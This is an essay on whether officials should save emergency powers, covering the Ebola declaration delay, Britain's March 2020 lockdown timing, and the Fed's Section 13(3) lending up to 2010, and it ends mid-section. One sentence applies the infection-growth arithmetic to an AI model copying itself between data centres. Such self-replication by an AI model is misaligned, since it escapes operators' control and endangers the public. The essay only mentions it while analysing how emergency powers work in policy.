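In July 2022, Barbara Ferrer, the health director of Los Angeles County, warned that an indoor mask mandate could return on 29 July if hospital admissions continued to rise. On 28 July she dropped the plan because infections and hospitalisation rates had stabilised, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Los Angeles County avoids new mask rule as COVID stabilizes* (2022). Santa Monica Daily Press' *LA County backs off mask mandate as latest COVID-19 surge stabilizes* reported that two county supervisors, Kathryn Barger and Janice Hahn, had spoken strongly against the mandate two days earlier. Given the timing, political pressure may plausibly have influenced Ferrer, but the reason she gave was the data. The week before, she had said that signs of a move to a lower risk level would be a good reason not to go ahead.

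In UC Irvine's *Los Angeles County holds off on reinstating indoor mask mandate* (2022), Andrew Noymer, a public health researcher who had supported the mandate, said that if nobody obeys one, "your mandate becomes a joke", and asked what that would mean for future officials. On this view, an order that people ignore puts future orders at risk, and an official could reduce that risk by enforcing the order as well as by holding it back.

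Chicago had set a higher threshold in May. WTTW News' *Chicago Won’t Reimpose Mask Mandate Until Hospitals Are Threatened* reports that Health Commissioner Allison Arwady said she would require masks only if COVID-19 threatened the city's hospitals, even if the CDC raised its risk rating to "high". Less than two weeks earlier, she had said the city would consider a mandate at that rating. Deaths were at their lowest level of the pandemic, which she credited to vaccines. Her policy kept mandates for a worse wave, but she said she was holding off because the current one did not justify them.

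### Research on health officers' reluctance

Interview studies explain why a health officer might hesitate to issue an order but do not measure how often officers held back. In focus groups for *A qualitative analysis of public health officials' experience in California during COVID-19*, officials described harassment, burnout and a lack of support from their county supervisors. They also wanted the police to enforce mandates. Former officials interviewed for *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic* described similar problems. One said her sheriff refused to help with isolation and quarantine orders because he thought they infringed civil liberties.

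An officer in that position might hold back an order because she expects it to fail, fears for her job or safety, or wants to save her authority for a worse outbreak. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need to ask officers about specific orders they considered and rejected. The Kansas study is also of limited use here because people who left their jobs may have faced more hostility than those who stayed.

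Missouri shows what officers can lose when a court does limit their powers. On 23 November 2021, a county judge ruled that local health orders to stop the spread of COVID-19 violated the state constitution. The state attorney general told health departments to stop enforcing orders based on the invalidated rules and did not appeal. According to *Engaging Community-Based Organizations to Address Barriers in Public Health Programs*, many local agencies then stopped parts of their pandemic response and other public health work. St. Clair County stopped investigating an outbreak of respiratory syncytial virus at a daycare centre.

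## Two delayed responses in health emergencies: Ebola in 2014 and Britain in March 2020

Unlike San Mateo County, the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2014 and the British government in 2020 had no higher authority ready to step in when they delayed. Investigators later examined both delays in detail.

### What an international emergency declaration does

WHO's strongest alarm is the declaration of a "public health emergency of international concern". Under the International Health Regulations, which bind every WHO member state, the director-general makes this declaration after taking advice from a committee of experts. The director-general can add temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and trade, but can't make governments follow them. *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation published by CBS News in March 2015,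 quotes an internal WHO document as saying that a declaration "ramps up political pressure in the countries affected" and "mobilizes foreign aid and action". A declaration does little if governments have learned to ignore it, so WHO seems to have more reason than most agencies to save this power for serious cases.

WHO first used the power in April 2009, for H1N1 influenza, or swine flu. The virus turned out to be milder than many officials had feared, and critics accused the organisation of overreacting. Governments left the power in place but did little to strengthen it. In 2011 a major review of the pandemic response proposed a $100 million crisis fund and an emergency health workforce, but neither was created. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), made up of outside experts who reviewed WHO's work on Ebola, judged that the world would have been far better placed if governments had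 carried out the 2011 recommendations. WHO declared another emergency in May 2014, over the spread of polio, so the criticism had not stopped its leaders from using the power altogether.

### From the first warnings to the declaration

WHO published its first report on Ebola in Guinea on 23 March 2014, according to the timeline in WHO (2015). Two days later, a memo to its Africa director listed alarming signs: the virus had never appeared in Guinea before, health workers were dying, and reports of infections were arriving from Liberia and Sierra Leone. In early April, a WHO spokesman said publicly that the outbreak was no different from earlier ones.

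By the middle of that month, at least 100 people had died in Guinea. Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office, wrote to headquarters that staff were seeing "the tip of an iceberg" and asked for half a dozen experienced responders. Pierre Formenty, a specialist sent to the region by WHO, reported that patients with no link to any known case were appearing all over the capital, Conakry. He concluded that part of the epidemic was hidden.

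On 4 June a WHO scientist, Lucien Manga, told Sylvie Briand, who ran the pandemic and epidemic diseases department, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. Briand replied the next day that a declaration would not help control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved. On 10 June she, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others warned the director-general, Margaret Chan, in a memo that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. They added that declaring an emergency, or even convening the expert committee, "could be seen as a hostile act".

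Joanne Liu, international president of Médecins Sans Frontières, says she told Chan on 30 July that Chan had the authority to declare an emergency and needed to use it. Chan declared one on 8 August, two months after Manga's message, when nearly 1,000 people had died. Chan later said that the first sign of a possible global emergency had come in late July, when a man fatally ill with Ebola flew from Liberia to Nigeria. But the June memo had already warned her that the disease might cross more borders.

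### Why WHO waited

The messages that AP obtained mostly concern how a declaration would affect the countries involved. WHO staff worried that it could anger African governments, damage their economies or interfere with the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. Briand told AP that for a developing country an emergency declaration was "sort of a death warrant". The objections in the messages would have been just as strong if WHO could declare any number of emergencies without making later declarations less effective, even though one director regarded a declaration as a "last resort", which sounds like an argument for saving it.

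In an interim report in May 2015, the panel said it was still unclear why warnings between May and July 2014 had not produced an adequate response, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). Its final report in July 2015 listed four reasons within WHO: concern about challenging governments, worry about trade and the economy, earlier criticism over H1N1, and missing data. Of these, only the H1N1 criticism concerns WHO's own standing.

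The panel did not rank the reasons or name an official who held back because of H1N1, and the June messages that AP quoted don't mention it. Even if the criticism influenced Chan, fear of being criticised again is different from a plan to keep the alarm credible for a worse epidemic. Neither AP nor the panel describes anyone at WHO relying on the research into whether false alarms weaken later warnings. The Ebola delay is therefore good evidence about officials who wait for diplomatic and economic reasons, but much weaker evidence about officials who wait to save a power for later.

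A WHO spokeswoman, Margaret Harris, said that "political considerations did not play a role" and that journalists had misinterpreted the documents, according to CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*. Her account is hard to reconcile with the "hostile act" memo or the panel's findings.

Poor information and overwork also contributed to the delay. Guinea's health ministry gave WHO only confirmed cases and deaths, and Formenty wrote that it did so to reassure foreign mining workers. A Guinean government spokesman denied that officials had hidden the scale of the outbreak. WHO was also dealing with polio and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), and its outbreak department had shrunk by about 20 per cent in 2013. The panel found that experienced staff had reported how serious the crisis was, but that their messages either never reached senior leaders or made too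 little impression on them.

### What the delay cost

Ebola infected more than 27,000 people and killed more than 11,000, according to PBS's *Ebola Outbreak Exposed “Organizational Failings” at WHO*. About nine-tenths of the deaths came after the declaration, but neither AP nor the panel estimated how many would have been prevented by an alarm in June. Matthieu Kamwa, WHO's representative in the Democratic Republic of Congo during an earlier Ebola outbreak, was sure an earlier alarm would have saved lives.

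Help increased after August. The United States ordered up to 3,000 troops to the region and promised more than a dozen field hospitals, Britain and France pledged clinics, and Cuba sent more than 400 health workers. The panel noted that control improved once governments understood the risk and sent resources. But by then the epidemic was much larger and more frightening than in June, so an earlier alarm might have brought less help.

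Briand's fears were partly justified. During the outbreak, more than 40 countries imposed travel or trade restrictions that went beyond WHO's advice. These hurt the affected economies and made it harder to bring in staff and supplies. Bruce Aylward, WHO's top Ebola official, said people had reacted to the declaration by wanting to restrict travel when they should have sent help. But delaying the declaration did not spare West Africa the restrictions, and the epidemic grew in the meantime.

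WHO argued that people confuse the declaration of an emergency with WHO's operational response, which it said had been strong from the start. The panel disagreed and found that WHO activated many of its own procedures late because of its judgements about the declaration. If the panel is right, the delay in declaring an emergency slowed work that WHO could have done without help from any government.

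The late alarm also seems to have damaged WHO more than the early one in 2009. The United Nations created a separate mission to take over the fight against Ebola. Some critics proposed creating a new agency for health emergencies or having another UN body lead the response. The panel preferred to keep WHO in charge, but only if it made fundamental changes. The two cases support the claim that officials who fail to act can lose the standing they hoped to protect, but they are too few to establish a general rule.

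Chan's choice was harder because a declaration is all or nothing. The panel suggested an intermediate alert that would bring in outside help sooner, and WHO planned to let member states discuss the idea in August 2015. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) argues that Chan already had a milder option, which was to convene the expert committee without declaring an emergency. She had done so nine times for MERS, which kept attention on the disease and produced guidance for governments. But a milder step is little use to officials who object to any public warning, and Briand and her colleagues thought that even a meeting might offend the countries concerned.

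### Britain's fear that people would tire of restrictions

British advisers' reasoning in March 2020 was much closer to the argument for saving a tool. They thought people would comply at first and then give up, whereas Morrow had doubted that people would obey a new order in San Mateo.

Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, co-chaired the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gave ministers a consensus view of the science. On 5 March SAGE advised the government to plan for social and behavioural measures. Until 14 and 15 March, Whitty and Vallance advised ministers to hold off on restrictions until closer to the peak of infections. They thought the public might tire of complying if restrictions came too early and lasted too long, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry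 report*. In its closing submission, OCMO (2024), Whitty's office said that the two men agreed on timing and that their advice reflected SAGE's central view.

According to the fatigue argument, public patience is limited, so officials should use it when infections are highest. This works only if patience declines over time, officials know roughly when the peak will come, and the size of the peak doesn't depend much on when they act.

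Behavioural scientists questioned whether the public would lose patience as the argument assumed. In mid-March several hundred of them signed an open letter asking the government to share its evidence for "behavioural fatigue". SAGE had its own group of behavioural experts, SPI-B, but the Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street also had behavioural teams. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, later found that this fragmented approach led to a lack of accountability for advice on fatigue and left SPI-B under-used (Hallett 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*).

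Later events don't suggest that the first lockdown used up the public's willingness to comply. The inquiry found that the "Stay at Home" campaign was effective at maximising compliance in spring 2020, and the government was able to impose national lockdowns in England again that November and the following January. The inquiry also found that trust suffered, partly because of confusing rules and allegations that ministers and advisers had broken them. Officials have more control over those problems than over how long an epidemic lasts. This evidence doesn't rule out fatigue, since people might have complied less if the first restrictions had started earlier and lasted longer.

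Advisers were also wrong about how much time they had. The attempt to contain the virus had failed by 12 March, but advisers did not know how widely it was spreading. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. They had not realised that the health service might be overwhelmed before the peak.

According to Pym, the BBC's health editor, Whitty also did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment, and thought it best to wait until WHO had accepted that there was a pandemic. The inquiry called this the wrong approach, given how far the virus had spread in Britain. So fatigue was only one reason for the delay, and nobody can say how much sooner ministers would have acted without it.

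### The inquiry's findings

*Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, which the inquiry published in November 2025, covers political decisions during the pandemic. In it, Hallett summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". The UK government introduced advisory measures on 16 March, including self-isolation, household quarantine and social distancing, and imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and thought it might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the advisory measures had started sooner.

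Hallett described lockdowns as draconian and said governments should avoid them if at all possible. In her view, the four governments had no choice but to impose them by late March, but only because of what they had done and failed to do earlier. Her conclusion gives officials who want to avoid a severe measure a reason to use a milder one early.

The inquiry found similar mistakes in autumn 2020. It concluded that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented England's second lockdown, which began on 5 November. Scotland introduced strict local measures quickly. Cases there grew more slowly than in England, and it had no nationwide lockdown that autumn. This suggests that acting early helped, although other differences between the two nations may also have affected their case numbers.

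Hallett criticised the delay, but her inquiry still called for tighter limits on ministers' emergency powers. Ministers had used public health legislation instead of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general emergency law. This choice let them act quickly but reduced parliamentary scrutiny. The inquiry recommended safeguards such as time limits and regular reports on how governments had used their powers.

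### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* estimates that the one-week delay led to about 23,000 deaths in England up to 1 July 2020. The figure is based on evidence from Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, and an academic paper by Knock and colleagues. In their model, acting a week earlier would have reduced deaths in the first wave by 48 per cent. The inquiry subtracted the model's estimate of deaths with earlier action from the actual number to get 23,000.

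The inquiry's executive summary said that modelling had "established" this reduction. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that wording overstated the certainty of a model that depends on assumptions. Ferguson also confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved both the lockdown and the advisory measures of 16 March a week earlier. The figure is therefore an estimate for moving the whole response, and moving the lockdown alone would probably have saved fewer lives.

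In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), accepted that "established" was too definite. He pointed out that the main report says only that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented that many deaths. He also noted that Knock and colleagues had not made clear how they treated the advisory measures. He defended the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, on the grounds that it rested on all the written and oral evidence, not just one model. The regulator had not questioned that finding.

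Other critics rejected more of the inquiry's reasoning. UnHerd (2025) accused it of ignoring peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affected mortality. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reported that two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, had challenged the 23,000 figure. In an earlier statement, *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) complained that the inquiry treated behavioural fatigue as a mistaken assumption without asking why officials had accepted it uncritically.

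Another limit of the estimate is that it stops at 1 July, so it can't show whether an earlier response would have prevented some deaths or only postponed them to the second wave. It also leaves out the harm that lockdowns caused, including delayed diagnoses and damage to mental health. But even a much lower estimate would mean many deaths from a one-week delay, and the benefit that advisers expected from waiting was speculative.

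### Why a short wait can be expensive

A week can matter so much because infections multiply. If 1,000 people are infected and the number doubles every three days, about 5,000 will be infected after a week. If restrictions then halve the number every ten days, it will take about 23 days to get back to 1,000. An official who waits a week to spare the public's patience would therefore need those 23 days of restrictions in addition to the ones needed at the start.

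The table shows how the effect of waiting one week depends on the doubling time, assuming in each case that restrictions halve infections every ten days.

| Doubling time | Infections after a week, starting from 1,000 | Extra days of restrictions to return to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | About 5,000 | 23 |
| 7 days | 2,000 | 10 |
| 14 days | About 1,400 | 5 |

With a 14-day doubling time, people get seven days of freedom for five more days of restrictions. That might be a reasonable way to save their patience, although more of them would become ill. With a doubling time of three or seven days, waiting uses up more patience than it saves. By this simple arithmetic, the inquiry's estimate of 48 per cent fewer deaths corresponds to a doubling time of just over a week.

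Poor data make waiting more dangerous. If there are four times as many infections as officials think and the number doubles every three days, the epidemic is six days ahead of their estimate. Officials who believe they can safely wait a week may have only one day left.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI incident only while the incident is still growing, for example when a model is copying itself between data centres. Officials might then have to act before they could measure how fast it was spreading.

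## The Federal Reserve's emergency lending power, 1932 to 2010

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, went more than 70 years without using its main emergency power to lend to a company that was not a bank. In the financial crisis of 2008 it used that power to lend hundreds of billions of dollars, and in 2010 Congress took part of it away. We would expect this sequence if the argument for saving emergency powers is right. But during the same crisis, Fed officials declined to rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers, and economists still disagree about whether they had a choice.

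### What Section 13(3) allowed

A bank takes in money that customers can withdraw at any time and lends it out for years. If too many customers want their money at once, the bank can run out of cash even though its assets are worth more than its debts. A lender of last resort, usually a central bank, supplies the cash and takes some of those assets as collateral, which it can sell if the bank does not repay. *Emergency Tools to Contain a Financial Crisis* (Walker, 2016) endorses three principles that Walter Bagehot set out in 1873: lend to solvent borrowers, take good collateral and charge a penalty interest rate.

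The Fed's ordinary loans go to banks and other institutions that take deposits. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act also let it lend to "any individual, partnership, or corporation" in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In 2008 at least five of the seven members of the Fed's Board of Governors normally had to approve such a loan. The regional Reserve Bank making the loan needed evidence that the borrower could not get enough credit from other banks, and it had to be "secured to the satisfaction" of that Reserve Bank.

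The act did not specify how much collateral was enough. Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt (2018), in *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response*, argue that the Reserve Bank had to reasonably believe it would be repaid in full, because Congress had authorised loans, not grants. The three men were the top lawyers at the Fed's Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Treasury during the crisis, so they are defending decisions they helped to make.

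### Seventy years of disuse

Congress passed Section 13(3) in July 1932, and President Herbert Hoover urged the Fed to start lending immediately. By 1936 the Fed had made only 123 loans, totaling $1.5 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020). The borrowers included a vegetable farmer and a typewriter manufacturer. In the 1960s the Fed offered to lend to savings associations struggling with high interest rates, but the danger passed before it made any loans.

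In 1967 the Fed nearly gave up the power voluntarily. Notes on the Crises' *From Relic to Indispensable* (2024) reports this from minutes obtained through a freedom of information request. An official who saves a power could therefore lose it to their own agency, as well as to legislators or judges, because the agency may decide that an unused power is not worth keeping.

Congress strengthened the Fed's emergency lending power twice while the Fed was not using it. In 1991, in response to the 1987 stock market crash, it removed a restriction that had kept securities firms from borrowing. Senator Chris Dodd, whose name is on the law that later cut the power back, said the change would give the Fed flexibility if the whole financial system threatened to collapse. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, Congress let the Board approve an emergency loan with fewer than five votes if other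 members were unavailable and the vote was unanimous.

The Fed kept its legal authority to make emergency loans through the years of disuse, but officials were left with few precedents. When the Fed's lawyers needed to establish that a company could borrow on its own promissory note, they could point to a circular the Board had issued in July 1932. Outsiders disagreed about what the power was for. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2002 review in which some people regarded it as a harmless anachronism, others as useful insurance, and others as "a ticking time bomb of political chicanery".

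### Bear Stearns in March 2008

Bear Stearns, the smallest of Wall Street's five big investment banks, was running out of cash by Friday 14 March 2008. The Fed's Board had two vacancies, and one of its five members was travelling and could not be reached. The other four used the rule added after 2001 and voted unanimously to lend to Bear through JPMorgan Chase, the bank that later bought it. To help with the purchase, the Fed lent about $28.8 billion to a company it created to hold some of Bear's assets. JPMorgan put in another $1 billion, which it would lose before the Fed lost anything.

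The Fed also used Section 13(3) to open the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which offered loans to about 20 large securities firms, including Lehman. The facility helped even firms that did not borrow from it. Lehman had never used it, but William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's markets group, said at the Fed's June 2008 meeting that some lenders had stayed with Lehman during a difficult period because they knew it could turn to the facility, according to the Fed's transcript.

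An unused power can therefore prevent harm, as long as people believe officials will use it. Donald Kohn, a member of the Board, feared that Fed staff would make the facility less useful as a backstop by pressing firms not to borrow. This pressure helped show that the facility was only for exceptional circumstances, but it also made borrowing look like a sign of desperation.

### What officials said about Congress and backlash

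At the June meeting, several presidents of regional Reserve Banks wanted to use Section 13(3) less. Thomas Hoenig of Kansas City said the Fed should use it "very sparingly" in future. Gary Stern of Minneapolis said officials might have to let one large institution fail if they wanted anyone to believe in limits on their support.

The main worry was moral hazard, the tendency of firms to take more risk when they expect a rescue. This concern is different from fear of a backlash, because even a rescue that Congress supported could encourage recklessness and make the next crisis worse.

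Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed came closer to the backlash argument. "Central bank credit is fiscal policy," he said. "It entangles us in politics." He feared that emergency lending could compromise the Fed's independence in setting interest rates. On this view, officials should use an emergency power sparingly to protect another power they need all the time.

Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, was also thinking about the legal future of Section 13(3). He asked his colleagues which amendments to the Federal Reserve Act they would support and which they would resist, and said their short-term measures should not prejudice that choice. Even so, he argued that markets were still fragile enough to justify the emergency facilities, and Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, wanted to extend them past the end of the year.

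Congress was not clearly hostile at that point either, three months after the Bear Stearns rescue. Alvarez told the meeting that Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee responsible for the Fed, was considering making the Fed a regulator for the whole financial system. Senators had not worked out what they wanted. The backlash premise does not predict that an influential legislator would consider giving the Fed more authority so soon after a rescue.

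Some Fed officials wanted Congress to restrict the Fed's emergency lending. Bernanke said the law could set criteria for intervention, as it already did for failing banks, so that the Fed would not have to rely on promises it might later break. Lacker agreed that "legislatively tying our hands" should be high on the agenda. If firms expect a rescue because officials are free to provide one, a legal limit can make a crisis less likely. The argument for holding back omits this benefit because it assumes that any curtailment is purely a loss.

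### Lehman Brothers and AIG in September 2008

Lehman had lost heavily on real estate, and in the week of 8 September its lenders and customers left. By Friday it had almost no cash. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went to New York to help arrange a sale, and the British bank Barclays nearly agreed to buy the firm. The deal collapsed on Sunday because British regulators required a vote of Barclays' shareholders, which would have taken a month or two. That afternoon Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's top lawyer, told Lehman's executives that the firm had to file for bankruptcy. It did so at 1:45 a.m. on Monday 15 September.

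The Fed did keep Lehman's New York securities business running, lending it between $20 billion and $28 billion until Barclays bought most of it on 18 September.

On 16 September, the day after the bankruptcy, the Fed agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurance company American International Group (AIG) in return for a 79.9 per cent stake. Menon (2026) says in *Clarity Before Crisis* that the Federal Reserve Act did not clearly authorise that stake, and that courts disagreed about it when a shareholder sued. He cites the AIG rescue as an example of what can happen when a statute gives officials broad emergency powers without defining when or how they may use them.

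### Whether the Fed could have saved Lehman

Bernanke has said repeatedly that the Fed lacked the legal authority to save Lehman because the firm did not have enough collateral. In 2010 he told the commission investigating the crisis that the Fed could have done it only "by breaking the law". Geithner has given the same explanation. Alvarez and colleagues add that Barclays needed someone to guarantee Lehman's trading obligations until Barclays' shareholders voted, and that the potential cost of the guarantee had no limit. Firms that examined Lehman's books the weekend before its bankruptcy had found large hidden losses. AIG, by contrast, could pledge shares in several healthy insurance businesses.

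Ball (2016), an economist at Johns Hopkins University, rejects this account in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*. He begins with Lehman's balance sheet at the end of August, which showed about $600 billion in assets and $572 billion in liabilities. Other financial institutions thought Lehman had overvalued its assets by $15 billion to $30 billion. After that correction, the firm's net worth was between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion. Lehman was therefore close to insolvency, but Section 13(3) did not then require borrowers to be solvent.

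The legality of a loan to Lehman depended on whether the firm's collateral would cover it. Ball first considers an extreme run in which Lehman has to repay everything except $115 billion of long-term debt and cannot sell any assets. It would need $455 billion and could offer $570 billion in collateral. He then estimates that, more realistically, Lehman would have needed about $88 billion to operate for weeks or months. It had at least $131 billion of assets that the Primary Dealer Credit Facility accepted as collateral.

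The last row of the table shows how far the Fed could have marked down the collateral before it stopped covering the loan.

| | Extreme run | Ball's likely case |
|---|---|---|
| Cash Lehman needed | $455 billion | $88 billion |
| Collateral available | $570 billion | At least $131 billion |
| Largest markdown that still covers the loan | 20 per cent | 33 per cent |

In June the New York Fed had asked another weak borrower, Countrywide Securities, for a margin of about 20 per cent. On those terms Lehman would have had nothing to spare in an extreme run. Ball's claim that a loan carried negligible risk therefore depends largely on the run being milder, but lenders might well have kept withdrawing money even after a Fed loan.

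The value of the assets was also uncertain. In June, New York Fed staff said that Lehman's reported capital looked sound but admitted that they had not checked its valuations of commercial real estate. *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, doubts that Lehman was solvent, that officials had the authority to lend to an insolvent firm, and that a loan would have limited the crisis.

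Ball has stronger evidence about why officials acted as they did. He found no sign in pre-bankruptcy records that officials had assessed whether Lehman's collateral was adequate, or that legal obstacles had deterred them. On 23 September Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. He first said publicly that the collateral was insufficient on 7 October. When the crisis commission later asked him for the size of the shortfall, he did not provide it.

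Bernanke has since said he regrets not being more straightforward in September. He may have been reluctant to tell a panicking market that the Fed had no way to save a large firm. That reluctance would explain his testimony, but not why the earlier records contain no legal analysis.

The Fed also treated Lehman's competitors more generously. It refused to let Lehman's London subsidiary borrow from the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, but from 21 September it let the London subsidiaries of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch do so. Ball argues that the Fed took more risk with Bear Stearns and AIG than it would have taken with Lehman, because it accepted illiquid assets from Bear and hard-to-value shares from AIG.

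Officials' comments on 16 September fit both accounts. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, said officials had had "no choice" because the Treasury did not want to put money in, but he also called the outcome "a calculated bet". Bernanke said they lacked criteria for intervening, fiscal backstops and "clear congressional intent". He described himself as "decidedly confused and very muddled", according to American Banker's *Fed Officials Found Crisis Tools Lacking, 2008 Record Shows*. He also described the decisions as judgements about costs and consequences, which would be an unusual way to describe decisions the law had forced on him.

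### Whether officials were saving the power

Even if Ball is right that officials had a choice, they may have held back for reasons other than preserving Section 13(3). He concludes that Paulson made the main decision and that Fed officials deferred to him, although the legal authority was theirs. Critics had attacked Paulson over the rescue of Bear Stearns and the government's takeover of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Paulson ruled out helping Lehman because, he said, "I can't be Mr. Bailout."

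That concern about backlash is explicit, but it is about Paulson's own reputation. Ball also concludes that Paulson and Fed officials underestimated the damage a bankruptcy would do. If they expected limited damage, they could justify refusing a loan without any theory about future powers.

The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, Hoenig told colleagues that letting the firm fail had been right because the market was "beginning to play the Treasury and us", according to TheBlaze's *Jokes, Worries and Great Expectations* (2014). His concern was moral hazard, which, like Morrow's reasons in San Mateo, had nothing to do with saving the lending power for later.

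The loan to AIG makes it even less likely that officials were trying to protect Section 13(3) from Congress. If they had been, they would hardly have refused to rescue Lehman and then approved a huge rescue two days later. BuzzFeed's *Fed Transcripts Reveal Who Knew 2008 Was Going To Be A Disaster* describes Lehman's bankruptcy as setting off the panic that brought AIG to the brink of collapse. If so, the two failures were stages of one crisis, and refusing to rescue Lehman helped bring on AIG's. This weakens the argument that officials were saving the power for AIG because its collapse would have been worse.

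### What Congress removed in 2010 and what it kept

In October 2008, before it took any power away from officials, Congress gave them more by creating the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which let the Treasury buy troubled assets and put capital directly into financial firms. Until then, the government's only tool for a failing financial firm outside banking had been the Fed's power to make secured loans. Alvarez and colleagues caution that new powers usually arrive too late when legislators write them during a crisis.

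Lending under Section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion in November 2008. The Fed recovered everything it lent, with interest, and made a profit of more than $30 billion, over half of it from AIG. Congress restricted the power despite the full repayment. The Congressional Research Service describes the crisis as a turning point in the Fed's standing with the public and Congress, arguably in large part because of its emergency lending. Some critics particularly disliked the secrecy about who had borrowed.

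The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ended the Fed's authority to rescue a single company. The Fed can now make emergency loans only through programmes with broad eligibility, and not to rescue failing firms. It also needs the Treasury secretary's prior approval. It must give congressional committees the details of its lending, including borrowers' names, within seven days of creating a programme, and publish them a year after the programme closes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, must review the programmes.

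The Fed could still lend to companies other than banks, and the act left "unusual and exigent circumstances" undefined. Congress also gave the government a new power to close down large failing financial firms in an orderly way, using money from the industry. Hoenig had called for something similar on 16 September 2008, and Bernanke had wanted clear rules in place before a crisis. So the act partly replaced single-firm rescues, and some of the officials whose power it reduced had asked for that kind of replacement.

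Congress restricted other agencies too. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had guaranteed banks' new debts during the crisis. It would now need a joint resolution of Congress to do so again.

### The argument over the new limits

Walker, a former Fed lawyer, thinks Congress made the financial system much more vulnerable by barring the Fed from making loans like the ones that saved Bear Stearns and AIG. He believes the system would have collapsed if either had failed, and he would allow such loans again if they met Bagehot's conditions. Geithner similarly wrote in his memoir that the biggest problem with the Dodd-Frank Act was "not enough emergency bailout authority".

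Others thought the limits were too weak. Sheila Bair, who ran the FDIC during the crisis, wrote that the rules on the Fed should, if anything, be tightened. Jeb Hensarling, a Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, said the act had "tried but failed to rein in" the Fed's emergency lending.

The House passed bills to limit the power further in 2015 and again in the next Congress, but neither became law. According to the Congressional Research Service, Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, warned that they would "essentially repeal" what was left of its power to respond to a crisis. Her successor, Jerome Powell, opposed further cuts because the Fed needed "to be able to respond flexibly and nimbly". Both had an institutional interest in keeping the power, but they were defending the narrower version that Congress had chosen in 2010, not asking to rescue individual firms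 again.

Menon thinks Congress should concentrate on writing clearer laws that define what counts as an emergency, what officials may do and for how long, and what they must disclose from the start. Samer Saffarini, a legal writer, expects stricter judges to stop agencies from "crying wolf". Menon replies that judges work too slowly for a crisis in which money can disappear within hours, and that fear of losing in court could make officials hesitate when they should act. Bernanke's confusion in September 2008 supports the case for clearer rules, though a rule written after Bear Stearns might not have fitted AIG, which was an insurer.

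### Whether refusing to rescue Lehman protected the power

The Fed let Lehman fail, but Congress still cut back Section 13(3) less than two years later. This does not prove that restraint is useless, because the Fed did not hold back consistently. It lent to AIG the day after Lehman failed and later gave special help to Citigroup and Bank of America. Congress might also have imposed harsher limits if the Fed had rescued Lehman.

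The refusal may instead have hastened the cuts. Ball thinks almost any outcome after a rescue would have been less disruptive than the bankruptcy. If he is right, the refusal led the Fed to make more emergency loans in the following weeks, which added to the anger that Congress acted on. If the sceptics are right that a loan would not have limited the crisis, the refusal had much less effect on how much the Fed had to lend. One case cannot settle this, because nobody knows how much the Fed would have lent that autumn if Lehman had survived.

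The longer history supports the backlash premise better. Congress left the power alone or widened it over seven decades when the Fed hardly used it, then narrowed it soon after the Fed had used it heavily. But the Fed had lent enormous sums to firms that many voters blamed for the crisis, so this is weak evidence that a single short order would provoke a backlash.

Congress banned rescues of individual firms but kept broad programmes, even though the broad programmes had supported far more borrowers. How officials used the power may therefore have mattered as much as how often they used it. But AI officials would find it harder to rely on broad measures, because an emergency loan programme helps many firms, while an order covering every frontier model would burden all their users.

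The narrowed power still let the Fed open six lending programmes in March 2020, when COVID-19 disrupted financial markets. That crisis hit many borrowers at once, which is the kind of emergency Congress had left the Fed free to address. The sudden failure of one very large firm would test the 2010 limits more.

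## Interest rates and the Bank of England: acting early, then restoring the tool

A central bank can use up a tool even if no legislature takes it away. In a downturn it usually cuts its policy interest rate, which makes borrowing cheaper and encourages spending. A bank that has already cut from 2 per cent to zero has almost nothing left to cut if the economy gets worse. Central bankers have therefore argued openly about whether to save their cuts for a graver crisis.

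### The case for keeping cuts in reserve

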